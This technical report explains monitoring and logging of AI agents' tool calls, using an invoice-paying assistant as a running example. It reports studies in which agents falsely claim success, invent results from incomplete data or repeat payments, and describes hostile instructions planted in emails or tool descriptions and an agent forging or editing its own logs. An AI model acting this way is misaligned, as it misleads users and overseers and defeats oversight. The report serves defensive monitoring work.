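# Runtime monitoring and automated checks for AI agents' tool calls: which failures can be detected, traced and logged

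## How an agent calls a tool and where a call can fail

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads a request, chooses a tool such as a database query, a mailbox or a payment service, reads what the tool returns, and repeats until it has an answer. Runtime monitoring means watching that loop as it runs and raising an alarm when something goes wrong. Conventional software monitoring alerts an engineer when a program crashes or a service returns a failure code. Agents produce plenty of errors too, but many of their failures produce none. For example, an agent may pay the wrong supplier, or add up only half the rows of a table, and then report success. A run that fails but looks successful and shows no error is called a silent failure.

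### The model, the harness and the tool server

A language model only produces text. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers, the model emits a structured request, ordinary code carries out the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. That code is the harness, the program around the model that parses its tool calls, runs them and returns the results. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same exchange from the side of the harness, which sends the model a request with a list of tools, receives a tool call, executes it, and sends a second request that includes the output. All calls and results therefore pass through the harness, which makes it the natural place to monitor a run or stop a call.

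The only information a model has about a tool is its description, which consists of a name, a plain-language explanation of what the tool does, and an argument schema. The schema is a machine-readable list of the tool's arguments, their types, and which ones are required. For example, a payment tool's schema might require an account number as text and an amount as a number.

Tools often live in separate programs, called tool servers, and many developers connect them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported in July 2026 that its main software kits were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month. MCP divides the work among a host, clients and servers. The host is the application that the user works in; it coordinates the model and, in this report's terms, contains the harness. It creates one client for each server to carry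 messages back and forth. Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation stays with the host, and servers should not be able to read all of it or see into one another. The July 2026 version also dropped sessions from the protocol, so each request stands alone, and a server that needs to connect two calls has to issue an identifier for the model to pass back. A server's log therefore covers little beyond its own calls, and only the host has access to a whole run.

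### A healthy run

Suppose a small firm sets up an accounts assistant with three tools. `read_inbox` returns recent mail. `get_transactions` returns payments from the firm's bank account between two dates. `send_money` takes an account number, an amount and a reference, and makes a payment. An employee types, "Pay the March invoice from Harlow Print, unless we have paid it already."

The agent calls `read_inbox` and finds invoice 2207, for €1,240, with an account number at the bottom. It calls `get_transactions` for transactions since 1 March, and Harlow Print does not appear in any of the 18 rows returned. It then calls `send_money` with the account number from the invoice, the amount 1,240 and the reference 2207. The bank's service returns a payment number and the status "completed", and the agent tells the employee that it has paid the invoice. The trace of the run is the ordered record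 of its messages, calls, arguments, results and times.

Each call passed through the same stages, and each stage has its typical failures.

| Stage | Typical failure | In the accounts assistant | Does an error appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chooses a tool | Wrong tool, non-existent tool, or no call where the task needs one | The agent skips `get_transactions` and pays an invoice that the firm settled last week | Only if the tool does not exist |
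| The model writes the arguments | Well-formed argument with a wrong value | The agent sends €12,400 | Usually not |
| The harness validates and sends the call | Malformed call | The amount reads "1,240 euros" where the schema demands a number | Yes |
| The tool runs | Lost response | The bank makes the payment, but the connection times out before the reply arrives | Yes, and it misleads |
| The result returns | Partial, stale or wrong data; hostile text | `get_transactions` returns 10 of the 18 rows; an email contains an instruction to pay a different account | No |
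| The model uses the result | Ignored or invented result | The bank refuses the payment and the agent reports it as made | The agent sees one, the employee does not |

### Calls that go wrong before they leave

*ToolMATH* (2026), a benchmark for long chains of tool use, separates several of these early errors in its analysis of failed traces: an irrelevant tool, a tool name that is not on the list, a call that breaks the schema, and an argument of the right type with the wrong value. A harness can recognise an unknown tool name or a malformed call with certainty, because it holds the list of tools and their schemas. OpenAI also offers a strict setting that makes the model's arguments follow the schema, provided the schema uses only a supported subset of the format. Neither measure catches a wrong value that fits the schema, such as €12,400 in place of €1,240.

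Wrong values often come from incomplete requests. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agent failures, cites an earlier benchmark of unclear instructions, which found that when the user leaves out a required value, models tend to make up a plausible one instead of asking. A schema that marks an argument as required may make this worse, because it forces the model to supply a value but can't ensure that the value is correct.

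When a call fails openly, MCP distinguishes two kinds of error. A protocol error means that the request itself was faulty, for example because it named an unknown tool, or that the server failed. A tool execution error arrives in an otherwise ordinary result with the field `isError` set to true, and covers a failed outside service, a broken business rule, or an unacceptable value such as a departure date in the past. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) says that clients should pass execution errors to the model so that it can correct the call, but may choose whether to pass on protocol errors. An earlier clarification by Model Context Protocol moved invalid arguments out of the protocol errors, so all argument validation failures now count as execution errors, and anyone who counts only protocol errors will miss them.

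### What the agent reads and what happened outside

A timeout is also an error, but it gives the agent little information. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, notes that the same timeout can mean a payment never ran, went through but its confirmation was lost, or is still in progress. Li tested how agents handle this in 25,930 episodes, using a sandbox of six simulated services with a hidden ledger of every effect that took place. When checking the records could reveal what had happened, the strongest models, instructed to act exactly once, repeated a write whose confirmation was lost in only 0.5% of episodes. When the first request was still in flight, the same models produced a duplicate in 56% of episodes. Checking before retrying is sensible, but here the models found nothing and tried again, and then the first request went through as well. Across the study, agents reported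 the task as completed in 90% of the episodes that contained a duplicate. Simpler recovery rules do worse. In *UndoBench* (2026), a plain retry after a lost confirmation repeated the action in all 400 trials on workflows that had no protection against duplicates.

The opposite mismatch, a wrong result returned without an error, is even harder for the agent to detect. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models on 24 multi-step tasks using fault injection, which means deliberately making a tool call fail or return altered data to see how the agent responds. When the tool returned an explicit error, the agents treated it as a problem in 91.3% of trials. When it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60%, they did so in 58.8%. Even the lower figure overstates how well they detected the faults, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of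 trials with no injected fault, although some of those reports will have been correct because the test environments produce their own errors. Incomplete data can cause similar mistakes. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported a total of $32,000 when the true total was $48,750.

*AgentCheck* (2026), a workbench for testing agents over MCP, sorts twelve tool faults by how visible they are to the agent. Timeouts and refused permissions are among the most visible. Stale data, contradictions and silently empty results are in the middle, and security faults come last, including hostile instructions in a tool's result or description. Such instructions can work because the model reads tool results as text in the same conversation as the user's request. An invoice that contains the sentence "our bank details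 have changed, please use the account below" may be honest or fraudulent, and the `read_inbox` call that returned it worked correctly in both cases.

An agent can also fail when it turns the tool's result into an answer. *ToolFailBench* (2026) distinguishes a model that calls the right tool but does not use the returned data from one that adds invented details to it. *HINTBench* (2026) has a label for a plainer fault, in which the tool reports a failure but the agent reports a success. For example, the mail service could not send a message, but the agent tells the user it was sent.

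*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often agents falsely claim success. It used 9,876 recorded customer-service runs by eight model families, from a benchmark that compares the final state of the database with the state the task called for. In one typical case, the agent announced a $686 refund that the database did not contain. In the airline and retail settings, 45 to 48% of failed runs ended with a false claim of success. The share was 3% in the telecom setting, where the simulated customer could check the outcome independently. Advani identified the claims by matching phrases in the closing message. This method is crude, but human readers agreed with the labels in 91.5% of a sample of 200. *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a benchmark built on everyday office tools, similarly found missing, incomplete or misdirected writes to calendars, notes, reminders or email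 in 95.4% of its failed runs, often after plausible intermediate work.

The bank's ledger, the tool's result and the agent's answer can all differ, and a monitor that reads only the answer is checking the least reliable of the three.

An agent can cause harm even when every tool call works. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar assistant that can list events, change them and send email. When a user books a medical appointment that clashes with a work meeting, the assistant moves the meeting and emails the colleague concerned, disclosing what the appointment is for. No attacker is involved. The harm comes from private data passing from one tool to another, and a check on any single call would find a valid tool, valid arguments and a successful result.

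### Detecting, locating and recording

Suppose the accounts assistant has paid Harlow Print twice. A system might raise an alarm, show which step caused the second payment, or keep a record that would convince an auditor six months from now. People tend to call all three "monitoring", but a system can do one well and the others badly.

Comparing the bank statement with the list of invoices would reveal the double payment but not its cause, which might be a timeout followed by a retry, a `get_transactions` result with missing rows, or a model that ignored a complete result. To tell these apart, someone needs a record of the intermediate steps. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the accuracy of the final answer doesn't show which step failed or what evidence supported the answer. Even a full trace doesn't ensure detection, because it can hold the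 evidence of a double payment for months without anyone looking at it.

### How to score a monitor

A monitor is anything that watches a run and can raise an alarm. It may consist of checks (code that always gives the same result on the same trace or state), statistics, or a second model that reads the trace. Three numbers describe how well a monitor works. The detection rate is the share of failing runs that trigger an alarm, the false-alarm rate is the share of healthy runs that do, and precision is the share of alarms that point to a real failure.

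A detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate, since a monitor that raises an alarm on every run detects every fault. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) therefore uses a test set of 637 runs with an injected fault, each matched with a clean version from the same episode, and scores a monitor by its detection rate on the faulty versions minus its false-alarm rate on the clean ones. A monitor with 60% detection and 5% false alarms would score 55 points.

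In service the same monitor may be close to unusable, because failures are rare. Take 10,000 runs of which 1% fail. Among the 100 failing runs the monitor raises 60 alarms. Among the 9,900 healthy runs it raises 495. Of the 555 alarms, 60 are real, a precision of about 11%, and whoever reviews them will open roughly eight false alarms for each true one. In general, with a share *p* of runs failing, a detection rate *d* and a false-alarm rate *f*:

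precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

On a test set in which half the runs fail, the same formula gives this monitor a precision of 92%. Only the failure rate has changed, so a precision figure from a balanced benchmark is almost useless for predicting precision in a deployment where failures are rare.

The formula also shows that reducing false alarms would improve precision more than better detection would here. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5%, with detection still at 60%, would raise precision from 11% to 55%, while perfect detection with false alarms still at 5% would raise it only to 17%. The false alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per call or per run. If its errors are independent, a check that wrongly flags 0.5% of individual calls will raise at least one false alarm in about 9.5% of healthy 20-call runs.

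## What gets logged about a tool call

A monitor can only use what someone recorded. When the accounts assistant pays Harlow Print, the harness briefly holds the details a later reader would want, including the account number, the amount, the bank's reply and the times of the call and reply, but much of this may never reach a log. Under the default settings of OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, the log would show that the agent called `send_money` and how long the call took, but not how much it paid or to whom.

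### Spans and traces

OpenTelemetry's basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a name, a start time, an end time and a set of labelled values called attributes. Each span has its own identifier and usually holds the identifier of the span that started it, so the spans of a run form a tree. The Harlow Print run has one span for the whole run, with four spans for model calls and three for tool calls beneath it. All eight share a trace identifier, and OpenTelemetry calls the whole tree a trace, even if the messages, arguments and results are missing.

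The bank's tool server keeps records too, on a different machine. Without a common identifier, an engineer would have to match the two sets by time, which becomes guesswork when many payments happen at once. The harness can avoid this by sending an identifier along with the call. In MCP it goes into `_meta`, a part of the request reserved for information about the request itself, under the name `traceparent`:

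`00-7c1e0a94d2b85f3360be417a9d52c8ef-a3d91f0476be2c58-01`

The first two digits give the version of the format. The long string is the trace identifier, the shorter one identifies the harness's span for this call, and the last two digits indicate whether the caller is recording the trace. The server creates its own span, copies the trace identifier into it, and names the harness's span as its parent. A search for the trace identifier then returns both spans.

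According to the proposal that added this convention to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) documentation, some software already worked this way, and a variant name for the field would break the link. Support is still uneven. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, adds the identifier to outgoing calls. With the 1.x versions of the MCP package, however, its server-side support covers only servers that run in the same process, and requires patching private parts of the package. The 2.x versions pass the identifier on without such patches. Even then, a bank that runs its own tool server may accept the identifier but never share its spans.

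Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) deprecates MCP's own logging feature and points developers to OpenTelemetry or, for servers that run as local programs, to standard error. Until the feature is removed, a server may send log messages about a request only if the client asked for them in that request.

### The standard fields and their defaults

OpenTelemetry publishes naming conventions for AI systems so tools from different vendors can read each other's records. The conventions are still in "Development" status, so names can change. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August. The fields below come from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, in a version that predates the move.

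| Field on a tool-call span | What it holds | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | The value `execute_tool` | Required |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | The tool's name | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | An identifier for this call | Recommended if available |
| `gen_ai.tool.description` | The tool's description | Recommended if available |
| `gen_ai.tool.type` | Whether the tool is, for example, a function or a data store | Recommended if available |
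| `error.type` | A short label such as `timeout` | Required if the call ended in an error |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | The arguments | Off unless someone turns it on |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | The result, if the call succeeded | Off unless someone turns it on |

With both optional fields turned on, the log entry for the payment might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "execute_tool send_money",
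  "trace_id": "7c1e0a94d2b85f3360be417a9d52c8ef",
  "span_id": "a3d91f0476be2c58",
  "parent_span_id": "5e20b7c9184fd36a",
  "start_time": "2026-03-31T09:14:07.212Z",
  "end_time": "2026-03-31T09:14:08.054Z",
  "attributes": {
    "gen_ai.operation.name": "execute_tool",
    "gen_ai.tool.name": "send_money",
    "gen_ai.tool.call.id": "call_03",
    "gen_ai.tool.call.arguments": {
      "account": "HARLOW-ACCOUNT-NUMBER",
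      "amount": 1240,
      "reference": "2207"
    },
    "gen_ai.tool.call.result": {
      "payment": "P-58113",
      "status": "completed"
    }
  }
}
```

The call took 842 milliseconds and has no `error.type`, so it ended without an error. With the default settings, the last two attributes are left out, and the entry for a call that sent €12,400 to a stranger would look the same as this one.

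The user's request and the model's answer are also not recorded by default. OpenTelemetry explains that this content is often large, is likely to include personal data, and may need to be accessible to different people within an organisation. For production systems where volume or privacy is a concern, it recommends storing the content elsewhere, under separate access controls, and putting only a reference to it on the span. The list of tools offered to the model is also not recorded by default. Without that list, the log doesn't show whether an agent that skipped `get_transactions` had the tool available.

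According to Greptime (2026), a database vendor, version 1.37 of the conventions replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. Logging libraries that already followed an older version are supposed to keep using that version until someone switches them over, so a firm can have both names in its logs at once. An alert that looks for only one name will then miss part of the traffic without producing an error.

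### Three places where an error can appear

MCP reports protocol errors and tool execution errors in different parts of the response, which affects what a log contains. A call to a tool that does not exist returns an `error` object with a numeric code, in this case -32602. If a bank refuses a payment for lack of funds, only the `isError` field shows the failure. Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, part of the documentation for one of its software kits, describes this response as a successful result at the level of the message format. A dashboard that counts only failed messages would therefore miss refused payments.

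Clients may withhold protocol errors from the model, so a log should record both what the server returned and what the harness passed to the model. Continuing after an error the agent never received is a different fault from ignoring one it did receive.

Timeouts can fall outside both categories. When the client software stops waiting, Model Context Protocol treats the error as purely local, so there is no error message from the server. Only the harness can log the timeout, and the server may meanwhile record a successful payment.

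The numeric codes are too coarse to identify a cause. Since the July 2026 version, for example, -32602 has also covered a request for a resource that does not exist. OpenTelemetry's `error.type` is also coarse, because it is meant to take few distinct values. A useful log keeps the full error text next to the label, since "insufficient funds" and "account closed" call for different responses.

### What each signal can and cannot show

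| Signal | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Whether the call returned an error | Whether a success was correct, or whether a payment that timed out went through |
| Latency | A slow or stuck service | Whether the result was right |
| Retries | Repeated attempts at the same action | Whether an earlier attempt had already taken effect |
| Arguments | What the model asked the tool to do, such as a payment of €12,400 | Whether the user wanted it |
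| Results | What the tool returned, including hostile text | Whether the data was true, current and complete |
| Token counts | A growing conversation, a loop or an unusual cost | Which fault caused it |
| Operating-system events | Files opened, programs started and network connections made on the machine | Effects on remote services, or the purpose of an action |

Retries are hard to count from a log of tool calls. If the connection breaks while a client is waiting for a streamed response, the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires the client to send the request again with a new request identifier. MCP also has the client repeat a call with a new identifier when the server needs more information from the user and returns a result marked `input_required`. Two `send_money` requests in a log could therefore be a dangerous retry, the harmless second half of one payment,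 or two payments that the user wanted. To distinguish these cases, the harness has to record an identifier for the intended payment that stays the same across attempts.

Token counts measure how much text a model reads and writes, where a token is roughly a short word or part of one. They appear on the spans for model calls, not tool calls, so the size of a tool's result shows up indirectly, in the input count of the next model call. The counts can show that an agent has read the same mailbox thirty times, but the difference between 10 and 18 bank transactions would probably be too small to notice.

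Operating-system events matter most for agents with a shell, the text interface through which a program runs commands on a computer. If an agent runs a script called `backup.sh`, the tool-call span holds the command and a successful status. The operating system can also record that the script opened a file of passwords and connected to an unfamiliar address, neither of which appears in the command. These events have no trace identifier, so the harness must log the command's process number to connect them to the call. Operating-system events would add little for the accounts assistant, because its important effects happen at the bank.

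### Twelve fields for checks on a run's history

The OpenTelemetry fields mainly describe how a call went. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) wanted to check whether a call was allowed, given what had happened before it. They replayed recorded runs from security benchmarks through a program that tests event logs against formal rules, and found that many rules couldn't be checked because the logs lacked the necessary data. For example, none of the three attack benchmarks they audited recorded real timestamps. They propose that every event in a trace carry twelve fields.

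| Field | What it records | A check it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| `timestamp` | Clock time | Was the consent for this export less than 24 hours old? |
| `actor` | Who or what acted | May this agent make payments? |
| `tool` | The tool's name | Does the task allow this tool? |
| `action` | The kind of operation | Does this kind of action need approval? |
| `object` | The thing acted on | Has the firm already paid invoice 2207? |
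| `recipient` | Who receives the money or data | Does this payee appear in earlier account records? |
| `source` | Where a value came from | Did the account number come from the bank's records or from an email? |
| `approval_id` | The approval for the action | Did someone approve this payee and this amount? |
| `session_id` | The session the event belongs to | Did the firm know this payee before the session began? |
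| `state_before` | The state before the call | Was the invoice still unpaid? |
| `state_after` | The state after the call | Did the balance fall by exactly €1,240? |
| `trust_domain` | How far the firm trusts the origin of the data | Did the payee's details come from a trusted tool? |

The paper ties time, recipient, approval, session and trust domain to particular rules. It does not work out a rule for each of the other fields, and the checks in their rows are only natural uses for those fields.

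An OpenTelemetry tool-call span records the time of the call and the tool used. The recipient and the object are usually in the arguments, if the firm has turned on argument logging. The span has no standard field for an approval, the trust domain, or the state before and after the call, so a firm that wants these has to add them itself.

Kekatos and colleagues argue that logging these fields takes little extra work, because the harness has them all available when it calls a tool. That seems right for the actor or the session, but too optimistic for `state_after`. The state after a payment doesn't exist until the bank has made the payment, and the harness has to fetch it in a separate call, which can itself fail or return stale data. They also point out that adding a field is not enough. In AgentDojo, one of the benchmarks, the user sends a single message and has no chance to approve anything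 after that, so an approval field would stay empty in every run.

### Who writes the log

Log entries may be wrong, because the programs that write them may be faulty or compromised. The harness writes most of the log. If the agent has a shell and runs under the same user account as the harness, it may be able to edit the log file. The tool server writes its own spans, and a malicious server can put anything in them. A correct trace identifier in a span shows only that the server received the request.

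The simplest way to protect the log is to have the harness send each entry immediately to another machine that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to existing ones. An agent that later takes over the harness can then write false entries, but it can't alter the old ones.

A proxy, which is a program that forwards messages between the harness and the server, can keep a second log to check against the harness's own. For calls over the web, the July 2026 version of MCP requires headers that name the method and the tool, so the proxy can record which tools the harness called without reading the rest of each request. If the proxy has 21 calls to `send_money` and the harness's log has 20, someone should investigate. The proxy will miss calls to tools that run on the agent's own machine, since their messages never cross the network.

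Such protections seem to be rare in research systems. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on agent traces and provenance and found little reporting of traces that are tamper-evident (built so that later changes can be detected) or attested (vouched for by a trusted component). They found these works by following citations from fifteen starting works, so they may have missed relevant work.

### Hash chains and signatures

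A hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value. The same data always gives the same value, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find different data that gives it too. In a hash chain, each log entry's hash covers both the entry and the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the *i*-th entry, *H* is the hash function and *h*ᵢ is the resulting hash. Changing one entry changes every hash after it.

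Real logs use hash functions such as SHA-256, whose 256-bit output is impractical to work out by hand. A toy function shows the same mechanism. Each entry is a single number, and its hash is the remainder when 31 times the previous hash, plus the entry's number, is divided by 997. For the first entry, the previous hash is 0.

Suppose the accounts assistant pays Harlow Print a second time because `get_transactions` returned only 10 of the 18 rows, and the earlier payment was among the missing eight.

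| Entry | Number | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_inbox` returns invoice 2207 | 2207 | 31 × 0 + 2207 = 2207 | 213 |
| `get_transactions` returns 10 rows | 10 | 31 × 213 + 10 = 6613 | 631 |
| `send_money` pays €1,240 | 1240 | 31 × 631 + 1240 = 20801 | 861 |

Someone later changes "10 rows" to "18 rows" to hide the incomplete lookup. An auditor who recalculates the second hash gets 31 × 213 + 18 = 6621, which leaves a remainder of 639. The log has 631, so the auditor can tell that the entry was changed.

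A more careful forger replaces the hash 631 with 639. The second entry now checks out, but the third does not, because 31 × 639 + 1240 leaves 112 and the log has 861. If the forger replaced that hash too, the whole log would be consistent, and the chain alone would not expose the changes. Deleting the last entry also leaves a consistent chain.

The firm can defeat this forger by keeping a copy of the final hash, 861, where the forger can't reach it. It might send the hash to an outside party every hour. The forger can still change anything written since the last copy, so copying the hash more often leaves fewer entries exposed.

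A digital signature is another way to protect the final hash. The signer creates the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that it belongs to that hash. The forger can calculate 112 but can't sign it without the private key. If the firm keeps that key on the same machine as the log, whoever takes over the machine can rewrite the history and sign the result. A separate signing service is safer, although it will still sign a false new entry if the harness sends it one. Signatures also don't prevent someone from presenting an old signed version of the log as the latest, so the auditor needs an independent way to know how long the log should be.

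The toy function would be useless in practice. Changing "10 rows" to "1,007 rows" leaves the second hash at 631, because the two numbers differ by 997. Cryptographic hash functions are designed to make such matches infeasible to find.

### Signed tool receipts

A signed log shows that an entry has not changed since it was signed, but not that the tool ran. A faulty harness, or an agent that can write to the log, might record a call to `get_transactions` that never took place and invent a result for it.

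A tool receipt is a record of a call, signed by the server that handled it. After a bank's server handles `send_money`, for example, it returns the call's identifier, the tool's name, the time, and separate hashes of the arguments and the result, all signed with a key that neither the agent nor the harness holds. A monitor then checks the signature, recalculates the two hashes from the arguments and result in the trace, and confirms that no earlier call used the same receipt. If the agent reports a payment of €1,240 but the receipt covers arguments with €12,400, the hashes won't match. If the agent invented the call, it won't have a valid receipt.

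Without the last check, the agent could present a genuine receipt from yesterday as proof of a payment today. To prevent this, the harness can put a new random value in each request, and the server must include that value in what it signs.

A signed receipt proves only that the holder of the key stated that this call took place with this result. A dishonest server can sign a receipt for work it never did, and a receipt that was accurate when signed can become outdated, for example if the bank reverses a "completed" payment an hour later. A missing receipt, like a timeout, leaves it unclear whether the payment went through, so the harness would have to check the account.

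### When an intact log is incomplete or wrong

Hashes and signatures protect what the log contains, but they cannot reveal a call that nobody logged. Developers often add logging one tool at a time and may forget one. Many tracing systems also keep only a sample of traces to save storage, so they may discard the trace that recorded a double payment. Programs that collect entries in memory before sending them can lose the last few in a crash.

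If the harness logs a call only after it returns, and crashes while the bank is processing a payment, the log will have no record of the call. If the harness also writes an entry before the call, the log will contain that entry without a matching second one, which shows that the outcome is unknown. Numbering the entries helps to find any that were lost on the way to the log store, because 1, 2 and 4 have an obvious gap. Numbering can't reveal entries the harness never created, so to find those, someone has to compare the log with an outside record such as the bank statement.

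A complete log can also accurately record a false input. If a fraudster sends an invoice with a changed account number, the log will contain the email, the number and the payment exactly as they occurred, and every hash will match. Such an input can also mislead a check. Kekatos and colleagues had a rule that trusted any payee who had appeared earlier in a structured recipient or sender field. Because the attacker could write text that the rule relied on, a single planted line in that format was enough to make it accept the attacker's account, even though nobody had altered the log.

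### What redaction costs

Arguments and results are often the most useful fields for explaining a failure, but they are also often the ones a firm has most reason to hide, because they contain names, account numbers, medical details and passwords. If the firm removes the account number from the `send_money` entry, a later reader can still see that a payment of €1,240 took place, but can't check whether it went to Harlow Print. Removing such details also makes it harder to find the step where a run went wrong. Truncating long results causes similar problems, since the missing part may contain the hostile instruction or the row that would have explained the failure.

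A partial solution is to replace each account number with a code calculated from the number and a secret key. The same account always gets the same code, so a monitor can still check whether a payee has appeared before. But it can no longer detect two swapped digits, because similar numbers get unrelated codes. The key is necessary because account numbers follow a known pattern, so with an ordinary hash, someone could try the possible numbers until one matched.

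Redaction can also break a hash chain. If the chain covers the full text of every entry, deleting a customer's name a year later looks the same as tampering. The firm can avoid this by storing the sensitive text separately and logging only a hash of that text combined with a random value. If it later deletes both the text and the random value, the chain can still be verified. The log will still show that the text existed, but nobody can recover it.

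### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, helping the provider monitor the system after its release, and letting the organisation that uses it monitor its operation. Unless other law provides otherwise, Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 places a similar duty on the organisations that use the systems.

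Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use. An agent that screens job applicants or assesses whether people are creditworthy will usually qualify. An assistant that pays a firm's invoices probably won't, but tax and accounting law may still require the firm to keep records of the payments.

Article 12 is much less specific than the technical schemes above. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the period of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems it lists no fields, and it does not mention hash chains, signatures or receipts. A provider has to work out which tool calls, arguments and results are relevant to the three purposes. If an agent rejects job applicants, a log with OpenTelemetry's default fields might be hard to defend,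 because it would omit the information the agent acted on.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them when it came into force in July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

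## Checks made before a tool call runs

To prevent a wrong payment, the harness has to run a check before it sends the call, because a log can only help explain the payment afterward. Some checks run when a developer installs a tool server or when the harness starts up, and others examine each call the model proposes.

### Approved servers and fingerprints

In the simplest start-up check, the harness connects only to servers on an approved list, so the agent can't use a payment tool that nobody at the firm has reviewed. Each entry should identify a server by its web address, or by its software package and version, rather than by name alone, because Model Context Protocol does not guarantee that server names are unique.

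A server can change after it has been approved, and security researchers call a harmful change of this kind a "rug pull". *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, points out that MCP gives clients no built-in way to verify that a tool is the same as when they approved it. In one example, a security team approves a server, and weeks later an attacker takes it over and edits the description of its `read_file` tool to include an instruction to leak data. The new description can redirect an agent even if the tool's code stays the same.

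A harness can detect changes to a tool's description or schema by storing a hash of both when someone approves the tool. At each later start-up, it recalculates the hash and, if it has changed, withholds the tool until someone has reviewed the new version. MCP-Scan, one of the defences covered in *MCP-DPT* (2026), combines this comparison with a list of approved servers and a scan of the descriptions for suspicious text.

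The harness should put the fields into a fixed order before hashing, or a harmless reordering will look like a change. It should also repeat the comparison whenever it fetches the list of tools, because a server can change its tools during a run.

| Change to `send_money` after approval | Does the fingerprint change? |
|---|---|
| The description gains an instruction to email the account balance to a stranger | Yes |
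| The developer corrects a spelling mistake in the description | Yes |
| The description and the code both switch from euros to cents | Yes |
| The code switches from euros to cents, but the description does not | No |
| The server downloads part of its code from another site, and that code changes | No |

The check can't distinguish between the first two rows, so someone has to read the new description to tell an attack from a correction. Ordinary changes are common. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) followed MCP servers through successive releases and found that 32.5% of the original tools had changed by the latest version and another 22.1% had been removed. A firm that runs the server itself can avoid most of these alarms by staying on an old version, but it then misses security fixes. It usually can't stay on an old version of a remote server.

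The firm also needs to keep the approved definition itself, since a hash can't show what changed. Public registries may not have a copy. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) compared successive versions of 8,900 registry entries and reports that the registry it studied does not keep versions of tool definitions. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) tracked a registry for 89 days, but its data covered only the registry's descriptions of servers, not the live tools.

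A matching fingerprint doesn't show that the approved version was safe. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) compared tools' descriptions with their code and found at least one mismatch in 775 of 2,214 servers, or 35%. In 24.8% of the mismatches, the tool had side effects that its description did not mention. If a firm approves such a tool, later fingerprint checks will pass despite the side effects.

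A matching server version does not show that a tool still behaves as it did. *ProbeID* (2026) repeatedly sent the same test calls to tools on 16 servers over several weeks. Seven tools began to return different results, although every recorded server version stayed the same. Some of these changes were harmless, such as updated weather forecasts, but the version number could not show whether a result had changed because of new data or new code.

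*ETDI* (2025) proposes a stronger fingerprint. The tool's provider signs each definition and includes a hash of the interface contract, a machine-readable description of the requests the underlying service accepts and the replies it gives. A change to the contract forces a new version and a new approval, even if the tool's description stays the same. This would catch a new required field, but it would miss the switch from euros to cents if the contract only says that the amount is a number.

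### Checks on the pending call

Once the model proposes a call, the harness can check it against the tool list, the schema and the firm's own rules.

| Check | Blocks | Lets through |
|---|---|---|
| The tool exists | A call to `send_payment`, which no server offers | A call to `send_money` when the employee only asked a question |
| The arguments match the schema | An amount given as the text "1,240 euros" | An amount of 12,400 |
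| The values lie in permitted ranges | An amount of 12,400, if the limit is 5,000 | An amount of 2,140 instead of 1,240 |
| The preconditions hold | A payment larger than the account balance | A payment to the wrong supplier, if the balance covers it |
| The caller has the right | A payment requested by someone who may only view the account | A mistaken payment requested by someone who may make payments |

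The Model Context Protocol requires servers to validate all inputs and control access, but a firm can't easily confirm that someone else's server does so. The harness can repeat the first three checks itself with little extra work. The firm decides the permitted range, and a tight limit can block legitimate payments. With a limit of €5,000, for example, the assistant will refuse a genuine invoice for €6,000 unless someone can approve an exception.

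Preconditions are harder to check because they depend on the world outside the harness. Suppose the harness finds a balance of €1,500, another program then pays out €800, and the harness sends the €1,240 payment. The check was correct when it ran, but the precondition no longer holds when the payment arrives. Only the bank can prevent this, by checking the balance and making the payment in one step.

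Permission checks depend on whose credentials the agent uses. If an accounts agent always logs in as the finance director, the bank will check the director's rights, whichever employee typed the request. The harness then has to check the employee's rights before it sends the call, or log in with credentials that carry only those rights.

### Why a "read-only" label is not a check

MCP lets a server label its tools. `readOnlyHint` means the tool changes nothing, `destructiveHint` means it may delete or overwrite something, `idempotentHint` means repeating the same call is safe, and `openWorldHint` means the tool deals with outside parties. A harness could use these labels to save a lot of work, for example by running read-only tools automatically and asking the user only about the others.

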